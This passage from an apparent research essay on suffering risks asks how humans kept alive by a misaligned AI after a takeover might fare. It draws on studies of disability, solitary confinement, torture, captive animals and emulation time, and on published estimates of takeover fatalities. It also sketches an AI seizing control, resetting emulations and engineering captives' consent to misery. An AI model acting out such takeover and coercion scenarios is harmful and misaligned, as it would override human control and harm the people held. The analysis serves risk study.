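so on these figures between half and 70 percent of the loss remains. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, studied more than 3,500 older Europeans and also found a substantial fall in well-being when a disability began, on all three of their measures. The psychologist Richard Lucas concluded that "adaptation is not inevitable", as *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* notes.

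Patients may also use the scale differently after years of illness, which researchers call response shift. Someone who used to judge life by work and travel may come to judge it by family. This can count as real adaptation, because the person now cares less about what they have lost. But a patient may instead mean "good, for someone in my condition" and feel no better than before. Bruno's scale was meant to avoid this by asking people to compare their lives with the best and worst times they remember.

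A third possibility is that unhappy patients die sooner. Bruno and colleagues found that patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were happier, and they acknowledge that either adaptation or early deaths among the unhappy could explain this. If early deaths explain it, the data underrepresent unhappy patients, whom an AI that let nobody die would keep alive.

### Solitary confinement

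The United Nations' Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact, and prohibit it for more than 15 days in a row. In a 2003 paper, the psychologist Craig Haney described interviews with 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, a California prison. Ninety-one percent reported anxiety, 77 percent chronic depression and 41 percent hallucinations. Haney had no comparison group in the same prison, so some of these symptoms may have begun before the isolation.

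Fatos Kaba and colleagues (2014) had a much larger sample, nearly 245,000 admissions to New York City's jails. Only 7.3 percent of the admissions included solitary confinement, but these accounted for more than half of all acts of self-harm. After adjusting for mental illness, age and length of stay, Kaba's team found that inmates who had been in solitary were about seven times as likely to harm themselves. Some may have done so to get out of their cells. That would make the figure a poor measure of mental illness, but it would still suggest that these inmates found solitary hard to bear.

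Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues reached a different result in Colorado. They tested 247 male prisoners repeatedly over about a year, and those in isolation did not get worse on average. Critics replied that some of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation and that the study relied heavily on the prisoners' own answers. Even if these criticisms are set aside, the study shows only that people who were mostly in distress at the start remained stable for a year, not that they adapted.

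A few people have endured far longer. Albert Woodfox spent about 43 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana and wrote a lucid memoir after his release in 2016. He credited books, political conviction and friendships with other prisoners, with whom he could sometimes talk, with helping him endure. He also described attacks of claustrophobia. His case shows that a mind can survive four decades of isolation, but we can't infer from it how many would.

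There is fairly good evidence that isolation harms people, though the size of the harm is uncertain. Solitary prisoners usually also lose exercise, daylight and most activities, so the studies cannot show how much of the harm comes from lack of company alone.

### Severe pain, torture and captivity in war

Rubin's patients did not expect constant moderate pain to be very bad, and Rousseau and colleagues found no link between chronic pain and later quality of life in their small sample. But severe pain is different. Nicole Tang and Catherine Crane reviewed studies of chronic pain in 2006 and found that sufferers were at least twice as likely as others to die by suicide. The nervous system does not reliably get used to pain and sometimes becomes more sensitive to it. In central sensitization, persistent pain signals make neurons in the spinal cord and brain respond more strongly, so even a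 light touch may hurt.

Torture has lasting effects. Zachary Steel and colleagues (2009) combined surveys of about 82,000 refugees and other people affected by conflict. About 31 percent had post-traumatic stress disorder, and rates tended to be higher in surveys where more of the people had been tortured. The surveys differed greatly in quality, and the better ones generally found lower rates.

Metin Başoğlu and colleagues (2007) interviewed 279 torture survivors from the former Yugoslavia. The survivors rated humiliation, threats and other psychological methods as about as distressing as physical torture, and distress and loss of control predicted later trauma better than the physical severity of the torture did. The survivors were recalling events from years before, and those who were still traumatized may have remembered them as worse than they were. If the finding is right, a captor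 could cause extreme suffering without any physical pain.

Prisoners of war vary widely in how well they recover. Brian Engdahl and colleagues (1997) studied 262 American veterans who had been prisoners of Germany, Japan, or North Korea and its allies. Of these veterans, 53 percent had met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder at some point, and 29 percent still did more than four decades after release. Among those held by Japan, generally in harsher conditions, the rates were 84 and 58 percent.

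The effects of captivity do not always fade. Zahava Solomon and Rachel Dekel (2005) compared 103 Israelis who had been prisoners in the 1973 war with 106 other veterans. Nearly 20 percent of the former prisoners who did not have post-traumatic stress disorder 18 years after the war had it after 30 years. Most of the former prisoners had been held for less than a year.

American prisoners in Vietnam did much better, although many endured torture and more than five years of captivity. Francine Segovia and colleagues (2012) followed 224 of them for 37 years and found that most never received a psychiatric diagnosis. Optimism at release was the best predictor of never receiving one. The men were mainly trained aircrew, older and better educated than most soldiers, and they kept in touch by tapping messages through the walls. They were also welcomed home, so their later health may reflect the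 conditions of their release more than the effects of captivity.

### Control and the hope of an end

Experiments on control are rare because researchers cannot ethically confine people to study it. Richard Schulz came closest in 1976, when he arranged for students to visit 40 residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place, some only knew the times in advance, some got visits at random times, and some got none. The residents who could choose or predict the visits ended up healthier and more active than the others. These two groups differed little from each other, so a reliable routine may be nearly as good as control.

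When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits had stopped, the residents who had benefited most had declined, while the others had not. Losing control or predictability may be worse than never having had it. The groups had only ten people each, so this is suggestive at best. Along with Başoğlu's interviews, it is a reason to think that control matters, but the evidence is weaker than for isolation or severe pain.

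Hope of an end is the least certain factor. In 2007, about 310 Italian prisoners serving life sentences signed a letter asking the president to let them be put to death, saying they would rather die once than a little every day. The letter was partly a protest, and no one can know how many of the signatories would have accepted execution.

Hope can also get in the way of adaptation. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2009) followed 71 patients whose bowel surgery had left them with an external bag. Some would need the bag permanently, while others expected surgeons to reverse the operation. Over six months, life satisfaction rose among the patients who had no prospect of reversal but not among the others. Smith's explanation was that people who expect to get their old lives back put off making the best of their new ones. Captivity is far harder to live with than a bag, but the study suggests that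 captives might adapt faster if they knew that no rescue was coming.

Long-term prisoners seem to adapt in a similar way. Susie Hulley, Ben Crewe and Serena Wright (2016) surveyed just over 300 people in England and Wales who had received life sentences of at least 15 years when they were young. Those who had served longer reported less severe problems, and many had found some purpose in education, religion or helping others. Each person answered only once, so the difference might partly reflect who was still in prison. The prisoners also had other people around them and, in nearly every case, a date when they could first apply for release.

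### Captive animals

Many zoo animals pace the same route, sway or repeat other movements with no apparent purpose, which biologists call stereotypies. Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason (2003) compared 35 species of carnivore and found that those with larger ranges in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their young. Polar bears, whose typical enclosure was about a millionth the size of their smallest range in the wild, did especially badly.

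Wide-ranging carnivores may struggle in captivity for reasons beyond a lack of space. In 2023, Miranda Bandeli, Mason and colleagues studied records of over 13,000 young animals from 42 species and found that species that keep moving to new places, instead of covering the same ground each day, had the most trouble. A larger cage would not help these species much without variety from day to day.

Intelligence is also a risk factor for abnormal behavior in captivity. Emma Mellor and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 1,400 pet and captive parrots from 50 species and found more stereotypies in species with larger brains for their size. Species that work to get at their food in the wild, such as by cracking nuts, were more likely to damage their feathers. Most of the data came from owners, who may not all have noticed the same things. Lucy Birkett and Nicholas Newton-Fisher (2011) watched 40 chimpanzees,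 which are among humans' closest relatives, in six zoos for about a thousand hours. All 40 behaved abnormally at least some of the time, although they lived in groups and their zoos tried to keep them occupied.

Modern humans stay in one place more readily than polar bears do, but they are more intelligent than parrots and need more to do. The animal studies therefore suggest that people might cope with living in a small territory, but not with having nothing to do there.

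Stereotypies such as pacing are only an indirect measure of misery. An animal may keep pacing out of habit after its surroundings improve, and Mason and Naomi Latham argued in 2004 that animals that pace are sometimes better off than those that sit still in the same poor enclosure. Zoos can reduce the behaviour by hiding food or adding objects to explore. Ronald Swaisgood and David Shepherdson combined the results of such attempts in 2005 and found that stereotypies fell by about half. Letting animals choose where to be may also help. Megan Owen and colleagues found that giant pandas were calmer when they could leave the exhibit for a back room, though they studied only two.

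Animals can receive good physical care and still have poor lives. Morgane Tidière and colleagues (2016) found that 84 percent of the 59 mammal species they examined lived longer in zoos than in the wild. Elephants were an exception in an earlier study by Clubb and colleagues (2008), which calculated a median lifespan of 16.9 years for female African elephants born in European zoos, against 56 years for those in a Kenyan park when deaths caused by humans were excluded. Survival in the zoos had been improving, however. For other species, zookeepers have been more successful at preventing deaths than at preventing boredom and frustration. An AI ordered to keep every human alive might likewise be better at keeping people alive than at preventing their boredom and frustration.

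### What this suggests about preserved humans

The forms of preservation differ greatly in the conditions that seem to matter. The table leaves out stored brain records and includes emulations on the assumption that they can feel something.

| Form of preservation | Control | Company | Severe pain | Prospect of an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed confinement with others | Some, over daily life | Yes | Rare, if the AI treats it | Perhaps none |
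| Isolation | Little, or over an empty world | None, or artificial | Not necessarily | Perhaps none |
| Repeated experiment | None | Depends on the experiment | Depends on the experiment | Each run ends, but the subject may not know |
| Deliberate harm | None | The captor decides | Likely | Only if the captor's aim is met |

People in undisturbed confinement would probably do best. If they had families, reliable routines and something to do, most might judge their lives worth living, as most of Bruno's patients and many long-term prisoners appear to. But even if most were content, there could still be a huge amount of suffering. If 28 percent were unhappy, as in Bruno's sample, that would be about 2.2 billion of eight billion people. Over about 1,650 years, their combined years of life would equal those of all humans so far. The percentage is only an illustration, since an AI could treat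 anxiety and depression far better than doctors can, or not treat them at all.

Isolation is more dangerous, even in comfortable surroundings. The AI that gives each person a private world and a budget of wishes would leave them with more control than any prisoner has, so comparing their lives to solitary confinement may be too pessimistic. How well they fared would depend largely on whether artificial companions could replace real ones, and studies of prisoners don't test that.

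Emulations that an AI keeps restarting for experiments would have no time to adapt. Bruno and colleagues say that locked-in patients may need up to a year to reach a stable level of well-being. Yoshiki's review includes two studies of patients who had been ill for less than three years on average, and both found problems such as anxiety and depression. However, one patient in the review who had been ill for two years reported a reasonable quality of life. If the AI restarted an emulation every week, patients in their first week would be a better guide to the emulation's experience than patients after eight years, but researchers rarely survey patients that early.

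Human adaptation offers the least protection against deliberate harm. Prisoners of war found relief in small things their captors had overlooked, such as a wall they could tap on. A superintelligence would overlook much less, and if its goal were to make its captives suffer, it could detect and remove whatever helped them.

All these comparisons have gaps that a larger sample would not fill. The patients and prisoners lived among free people, many of whom visited them, campaigned for them or nursed them. If an AI held everyone, nobody outside could help, though captives would also have no free people to envy. An AI could alter people's brains so that they felt content, or so that they never got used to anything, and neither has a real precedent. Everyone in these studies could also expect to die eventually. Bruno's longest-surviving patient had been locked in for 28 years and Woodfox was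 in solitary for 43, but an AI that could stop people from ageing could hold them for far longer.

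## What very long durations would add

How much worse a million years of captivity would be than a few decades depends partly on how much of that time the person experiences. Someone with a biological body would live through it at the normal rate, but someone stored as a brain record might experience none of it, or far more than a million years.

### Subjective time

Subjective time is how much time passes for a mind, as opposed to on a clock outside it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, calculate the duration of an experience by multiplying clock time by the speed of the computation. An AI need not run a brain record all the time, so the full calculation has a third factor:

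subjective time = clock time × running speed × share of time running.

Suppose an AI stores a record for a million years and runs it for one of them, at the speed of an ordinary brain. The emulation experiences

1,000,000 years × 1 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 year.

If the AI runs the same record for one year at a thousand times that speed, the emulation experiences

1,000,000 years × 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 years.

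| What the AI does with the record over a million years | Subjective time |
|---|---|
| Never runs it | None |
| Runs it for one year at ordinary speed | 1 year |
| Runs it for one year at ordinary speed, restarting it every morning | 365 separate days |
| Runs it for one year at 1,000 times ordinary speed | 1,000 years |
| Runs it throughout at 1,000 times ordinary speed | 1 billion years |

All five people were "preserved for a million years". An emulation running at a million times ordinary speed would experience a year in about 32 seconds, and eight billion of them would together live through as many years in about four hours as all humans in history have. Nobody knows whether an AI could run that many emulations at that speed, but if it could, an s-risk might be over before anyone outside noticed.

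Running an emulation at high speed could also isolate it. If it ran a thousand times faster than the person it was talking to, a ten-second wait for a reply would feel like nearly three hours. Unless the AI ran other people at the same speed, the emulation would be almost as isolated as a prisoner in solitary confinement.

### Whether a faster mind suffers more

Bostrom and Shulman think that running a computation in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience. On that view, a thousand subjective years of misery that fit into one year of clock time are as bad as a thousand ordinary years of it. Mogensen (2023) argues against this view in *Welfare and Felt Duration*. He does not claim to prove that clock time is what matters, but he finds the idea more plausible than it first appears. If clock time is what matters, the thousand subjective years would be about as bad as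 one ordinary year.

His argument is that no good account of what subjective time consists in explains why it should matter. On one account, an event feels longer when more conscious thoughts accompany it, but the speed of someone's thoughts doesn't seem to make a pain worse in itself. On another, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more of them. More frames might make a pain worse if there were unconscious gaps between them, because extra frames would fill the gaps. But if each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap *y*, filling every gap makes the pain at most

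1 + *y*/*x*

times as bad. With frames of 10 milliseconds and gaps of 40, which are invented figures, the limit is five times, far short of a thousand. Even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more clock time.

Many people reject Mogensen's conclusion because of a thought experiment in which computers replay a woman's whole life, once in under an hour and once over decades. She has the same experiences in both replays and could not tell which one she was in, so both seem equally good or bad for her. Mogensen replies by imagining a mind with almost no memory that is in constant pain for either one second or two. One can match each instant of the shorter pain with an instant of the longer one that feels the same, but two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

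A commenter on *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his paper, pointed out that slowing a computer's clock only lengthens the pauses between its steps. If nothing happens during a pause, it should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. This is a strong objection to measuring an emulation's suffering by elapsed time. By that measure, an AI could turn a minute of pain into a century of it by leaving the computer idle between steps.

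Even someone who mostly agreed with Mogensen could not ignore running speed. If they gave a 20 percent chance to subjective time being what matters and 80 percent to clock time, the fast year would count on average as

0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 201 years.

The dispute is only about how bad the pain would be. On either view, the emulation would have had a thousand years of thoughts, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a human mind could bear a life that long.

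### The tedium of immortality

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that nobody has reason to want to live forever. He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has used an elixir to remain 42 for three hundred years and has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything.

Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give people a reason to go on living. A wish to finish a novel can be categorical. A wish not to be hungry usually isn't, because it only matters to someone who is going to be alive anyway. He reasoned roughly as follows:

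1. A future is worth wanting for oneself only if one would still be the same person and it would serve aims one has now.
2. If someone's character stays the same, then sooner or later everything that could matter to a person of that character will have happened. Their categorical desires run out, and life becomes tedious.
3. If their character keeps changing so that new desires replace the old, the later person will have aims that mean nothing to the present one.

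An endless life would therefore either become tedious or cease to be one's own.

In 1994 John Martin Fischer replied that Williams had overlooked a kind of pleasure. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarizes his argument that some pleasures exhaust themselves, but people can enjoy others repeatedly with enough time in between. Few people want to climb the same mountain twice just to prove they can, but good food and music remain enjoyable for most of a lifetime. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) adds that some categorical desires may have no end, such as a scientist's desire to understand the universe.

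Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, distinguish two kinds of boredom. Situational boredom is a response to particular circumstances, such as a dull lecture, while habitual boredom is a lasting lack of interest in almost everything. Someone can be habitually bored at twenty after very little repetition, so habitual boredom need not be caused by a long life. They conclude that Williams has not shown that boredom is inevitable. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) argues that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims.

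These replies are much less comforting for captives. The pleasures Fischer describes stay fresh only if people can space them out. Big Questions Online's *How Does a Belief in Immortality Affect the Way We Live Now?* (2014) makes the same point about projects, noting that even reading becomes boring without a break. A captive who could not choose when to stop would lose this protection against boredom. An unchanging cell would also produce what Bortolotti and Nagasawa call situational boredom, and a captive could not relieve it in the usual way, by going somewhere else.

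An AI could give its captives plenty of variety. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books. Someone who read one a day would need about 356,000 years to finish them, and other captives could keep writing more.

But variety might not be enough. In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin argues that the main threat to a meaningful immortal life is change in what the world offers, rather than repetition or the satisfaction of all one's desires. A doctor might have no illness left to treat, or a sailor no sea left to sail. Free people could look for something else to value, but captives would depend on whatever the AI had kept.

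Williams was also writing about endless life, and no captivity would be endless if the universe eventually runs out of usable energy. But Elina lived for only about three centuries, so if her case is at all realistic, tedium could begin long before the energy runs out. Tedium alone would probably not be severe enough to make captivity an s-risk, but it would matter more if it turned into despair.

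### What forgetting would change

Boredom and dread depend on memory. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about two bits of information per second. At that rate, someone awake for sixteen hours a day would accumulate about five terabytes in a million years. An AI could easily store that much, but nobody knows whether a brain, or a faithful emulation of one, could.

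A preserved person might instead forget old events as new ones arrived. Suppose a memory of age *t* keeps a share *e*^(−*t*/τ) of its original strength, where τ is the average time it lasts. After *T* years, all the person's memories together amount to

τ(1 − *e*^(−*T*/τ))

years' worth at full strength. If τ is 50 years, that comes to 43 years' worth after a century and never exceeds 50. Someone who had lived for a million years would remember about as much as someone who had lived for three hundred, and might be no more bored. A reader with such a memory would have forgotten the first books long before reaching the last. 1000-Word Philosophy mentions forgetting as one way in which people could "recycle" their categorical desires.

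Forgetting would be much less welcome to someone who was suffering. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new memories after brain surgery in 1953, kept asking when his uncle would visit. Each time someone told him that his uncle had died, he grieved as if for the first time. If an AI restarted an emulation every morning for a thousand subjective years, the emulation would go through its first day of captivity about 365,000 times without learning that it could survive the day.

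People can also remain upset by something they have forgotten. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2010) showed sad film clips to five patients with severe amnesia. The patients stayed sad well after they had forgotten most of what they had seen. If a captive forgot events but kept the feelings they caused, dread could build up without the captive knowing why. A complete reset would prevent this by restoring the captive's moods along with everything else.

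Even a complete reset would not undo the suffering that came before it. Mogensen considers a mind with almost no memory and says that two minutes of pain are worse for it than one, although it can't tell the difference. If so, the total suffering over a thousand years of resets could be as large as in one continuous life of the same length. It would be larger if the first day was the worst, because each reset would repeat it.

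### Control over a mind's workings

The AI could easily reset an emulation by reloading a file, without understanding how the brain worked. Other changes would require it to know which parts of the brain produced which feelings.

Some people's brains already work in ways that an AI might imitate. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues described a Scottish woman who had felt almost no pain all her life and often noticed burns only when she smelled her skin burning. She also scored zero on a standard anxiety questionnaire. They traced both to two genetic differences affecting a substance in the body that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis. Her case suggests that a normal human life is possible with very little pain or fear, though it cannot show how well everyone else would do with the same changes.

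An AI could use similar knowledge to make captivity worse. Hedonic adaptation presumably depends on changes in the brain, and an AI could reverse them as they occurred. The captive would remember years of imprisonment but feel as bad as in the first week. An AI might do this if it were holding hostages or running experiments in which every trial had to start from the same mood. An AI that only wanted quiet captives would have reason to help them adapt instead.

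Trying to make people content could also go wrong. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate parts of their own brains, and many people took this as evidence of intense pleasure. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge later argued that such stimulation can make an animal want something without enjoying it. An AI that judged contentment by behaviour might produce captives who constantly sought a reward but took little pleasure in it.

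### Whether engineered contentment would still be bad

Even if the AI succeeded in making its captives really feel content, something might still be wrong. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing everything was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, be a certain kind of person, and be in touch with something deeper than a man-made world.

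People's reluctance to enter an experience machine, which would simulate a pleasant life, may partly be a preference for the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 percent did. The second case is closer to that of a captive choosing between a pleasant illusion and an unpleasant reality. But the survey was small, and the students were choosing for themselves, which an AI's captives might never get to do.

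Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three groups. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and suffering matter. Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Objective list theorists hold that things such as knowledge, friendship and freedom are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

| What the AI does | Pleasure | Desire | Objective goods |
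|---|---|---|---|
| Makes people happy in empty cells | Good | Good by their new desires, bad by their old ones | Bad in most respects |
| Makes people approve of captivity while they still suffer | Bad | Good by their new desires, bad by their old ones | Bad |
| Leaves their minds alone and gives them good company and real work | Depends on how they feel | Mixed, if they still want to leave | Good except for freedom |

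Desire theories give two answers, depending on whose desires count. If only present desires count, an AI could improve anyone's welfare by making them want whatever they already had. Many desire theorists avoid this by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed, or by excluding desires that someone else has implanted. It is hard to say exactly which desires count as implanted, since parents and teachers also shape what people want.

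The case in the second row of the table is the most dangerous, because an AI could easily mistake it for the case in the first. Bostrom and Shulman warn against "engineered consent to misery" in digital minds and say that people should avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of being created. The same reasoning applies to preserved humans whom an AI has edited to say that they don't mind.

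If people really were content, their situation would not be an s-risk on any of these theories, though it could still be a terrible loss.

### Whether twice as long is twice as bad

The simplest way to measure suffering is to multiply its intensity by its duration. By this measure, ten years of constant misery are ten times as bad as one. The life-year estimates in earlier sections assume something like this, but misery might not stay constant for a million years.

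If captives lose some fixed amount of happiness and eventually recover half of it, the other half lasts as long as they do. A million years of captivity then add up to about 500,000 years at the original intensity. If their misery instead keeps halving every *h* years, the total can never exceed

*h* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*h*

years at the original intensity, however long they live. With *h* at 200 years, the limit is about 290 years. Yet misery that halves every 200 years falls by only 2.4 percent in the first seven, too little for the surveys of disabled people to distinguish from no recovery at all. Human evidence therefore cannot show whether a million years of captivity would be about as bad as three centuries of it or more than a thousand times worse.

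Misery could also grow with time, if people lost hope or if a pain became harder to bear each time it returned. Mogensen notes that some philosophers think the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. If badness were the square of intensity, one hour at intensity 10 would count for 100, and two hours at intensity 5 would count for 50. Captors would then do more harm by concentrating the same amount of pain into fewer hours.

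On some versions of the desire theory, duration matters much less. A commenter on *Welfare and felt duration*, a forum page about Mogensen's paper, argued that people's wishes about marriage, children or the state of the world do not become more important in proportion to how fast they experience time. Someone who wanted children and could never have them would lose something important, but perhaps not a thousand times as much over a thousand years as over one.

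Very long durations also raise the question of whether enough mild discomfort can be worse than agony. In 1996, Larry Temkin compared two years of torture with slightly milder pain that lasted several times as long. Most people would consider the longer pain worse. The same seems true if the pain again becomes slightly milder and much longer. After enough of these steps, the pain is something like an occasional mosquito bite over an extremely long life. If every step made things worse, the mosquito bites must be worse than the torture, which hardly anyone believes. One must therefore accept that conclusion, find a step at which longer pain stops being worse, or deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step.

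Ordinary lives are too short to raise the question of whether mild discomfort, if it lasts long enough, can be worse than torture. If an AI kept eight billion people captive for a billion years, the answer would determine whether their mild boredom was a worse outcome than a short period of torture for a few of them. Someone who thinks mild discomfort can never add up to torture would count far fewer preservation scenarios as s-risks.

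### The absence of an exit

Elina Makropulos could end her life by refusing the next dose of the elixir, and she welcomes death at the end of the play. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) asks readers whether they would take an elixir if its effects were irreversible and suicide was not an option.

An exit is valuable mainly because it limits how bad things can get. Suppose a person has an even chance of a million years of good life or a million years of equally bad life. Without an exit, the two prospects cancel out. If the person can leave soon after life turns bad, almost all of the bad prospect disappears and the good one remains. An exit would therefore be very valuable even if people seldom used it.

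Knowing that one can leave may also make a bad situation easier to bear. In experiments that David Glass and Jerome Singer ran around 1970, people worked while hearing bursts of loud noise. Some had a button that would stop the noise, though the experimenters asked them not to press it unless they had to. Hardly anyone did, but those with a button later worked longer on frustrating puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes. The results suggest that people can benefit from having a way out even if they never use it, though half an hour of noise is very different from captivity, and the experiments measured performance more than distress.

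Whether confinement adds any further harm depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would say that it does no harm to a contented person who never thinks about leaving and would not want to. Someone who counts freedom as an objective good would say that it does, though it is hard to believe that this harm is as great as that of being unable to leave a life of pain.

An emulated person would find it especially hard to be sure that they could die permanently. If the AI stopped running the emulation but kept a saved copy, the AI could start the same person again, perhaps from a point before they had asked to die. A promise to let someone die would be reliable only if the AI also destroyed every copy, and the person would have no way to check that it would.

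## How likely preservation is, and whether it would be worse than extinction

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how likely an AI is to keep humans in lasting misery, but several writers have estimated how many people would survive a takeover, which gives a starting point.

### Estimates of survival after a takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is overwhelmingly more likely than survival, but give no percentage. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare their warning to telling a friend who is about to drink poison that they will die. A brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralysed, which is no reason to drink the poison. Yudkowsky and Soares think survival after an AI takeover would probably be bad too.

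Greenblatt gives numbers. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from 2025, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would cause extinction about 25 percent of the time and kill about half of all people on average. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. The largest cause of death is industry that makes the Earth uninhabitable, and he estimates people's chances of surviving it in four steps:

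1. There is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, because it cares about them or because someone would compensate it.
2. There is a 20 percent chance that a small motive is not enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing against rivals. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about 70 percent.
3. There is a 30 percent chance that the AI has a much larger motive and would give up more than a thousandth of its resources for humans. He thinks this cuts the 20 percent in step 2 to about 15 percent, and 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72.
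4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, which raises the chance a little more, to about 75 percent.

In the other 25 percent of cases, industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and in 15 percent it kills everyone. He adds a 5 percent chance of extinction from the takeover itself and 4 percent from an AI that actively wants to kill people, which makes 24 percent, or roughly 25. If humanity avoids extinction, he expects about 35 percent of people to die anyway, so the average share of deaths is

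0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at 35 percent. He also gave separate odds for the two kinds of motive: 35 percent that the AI itself cares enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive, and 75 percent that trade would give it a reason to, provided that it cares about acausal trade and nobody pays more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

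1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

close to his original 85 percent. But he accepts that they are linked, since both depend on how common kindness is among powerful minds, so the combined figure should be lower.

One of Greenblatt's critics put the chance that kindness would save people at 25 percent at most, and thought trade was even less promising. The critic argued that some aliens might prefer an unchanged stored copy of humanity to a living population that had changed over millions of years. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that they considered as bad as killing them. The critic suspected that aliens might respect human wishes about as much as humans respect the wishes of trees.

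### Where bad preservation falls in Greenblatt's figures

It would be a mistake to read Greenblatt's estimate as saying that half of humanity would be fine. His definition of death includes several kinds of preservation, and his definition of survival includes some miserable lives:

| What happens to a person | How Greenblatt counts it |
|---|---|
| The AI kills them and keeps no record | Dead |
| The AI stores a record and never runs it | Dead |
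| The AI runs them as an emulation, which they would reject on reflection | Dead |
| The AI alters them drastically without their informed consent | Dead |
| The AI keeps them in their own body, unaltered, in misery | Alive, though he notes that this could be worse than death |
| The AI leaves them to live tolerably | Alive |

Bad preservation could therefore make up part of the "dead" half, part of the surviving half, or almost none of either. Greenblatt set out to estimate fatalities and gives no number for bad preservation. How the survivors fare would depend on why the AI kept them alive, which he says he ran out of time to discuss in detail. He expects that an AI with odd preferences about humans would probably do far less harm than one that set out to maximize suffering.

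### What the claim of comparable probability rests on

Sotala and Gloor claim in their abstract that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. Their argument is weaker than this claim, because they describe several ways s-risks could come about and defend each as plausible, but never estimate how likely any of them is.

Much of the case for pessimism about the future comes from history. Better ships made the transatlantic slave trade possible, and industrial farming made meat cheap by keeping billions of animals in bad conditions, so greater wealth and skill do not reliably reduce suffering. Pessimists also argue that competition can force people to give up things they value, and that a good future requires many things to go right while a single failure can ruin it. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* similarly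 argues that nearly every past society committed atrocities, often without recognizing them as such, so it would be suspicious if atrocities had ended thirty years ago.

Sotala and Gloor also report arguments on the other side. One is that people are "not evil, just lazy", and stop causing suffering once they have an easier way to get what they want. Carl Shulman suggested another, that advanced civilizations might devote resources to producing pleasure or suffering as efficiently as possible. Even a slight bias towards kindness could then make total happiness exceed total suffering, though the amount of suffering could still be astronomical.

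Most of this evidence concerns minds that somebody creates or societies run by humans, so even if s-risks as a whole were as likely as extinction, preserved humans might account for a tiny part of the total. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. His claim and Sotala and Gloor's could both be right, since his covers only the worst cases.

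Expert surveys do not establish how likely preservation is or whether it would be worse than extinction. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 percent or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Because the question combined these outcomes, a researcher who expected everyone to die could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to live in captivity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, neither of which measures survivors' wellbeing.

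### Breaking the probability into conditions

At least six conditions must hold for people to suffer for a very long time under an AI's control. The percentages in the table are invented to show how different assumptions change the result. Each percentage is the chance that a condition holds if all the earlier ones do.

| Condition | Sceptical | Middle | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | 5% | 20% | 50% |
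| It keeps humans in some form | 5% | 50% | 75% |
| Their minds are running | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Their state is worse than death | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| The AI keeps this up for centuries or longer | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody can leave, even by dying | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| All six | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 12 |

The worried result is about 35,000 times the sceptical one, although the values in each row differ by no more than a factor of 15. The outcome would also have to involve enough people, or enough copies of them, to count as an s-risk.

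These estimates are speculative, and they give no one reason to despair. They are almost no help in predicting what will happen to any particular person, and every path to these outcomes begins with a takeover that has not happened and that many people are trying to prevent.

The chance of takeover matters a great deal to the total but not at all to the comparison with extinction, because both outcomes require it. If *k* is the chance that the AI keeps humans in some form and *m* is the product of the last four conditions, then keeping nobody is more likely than lasting misery by a factor of

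(1 − *k*) / (*k* × *m*).

This comes to 19,000 in the sceptical column, 67 in the middle one and 1.4 in the worried one. People with the same view of how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree about whether preservation deserves attention.

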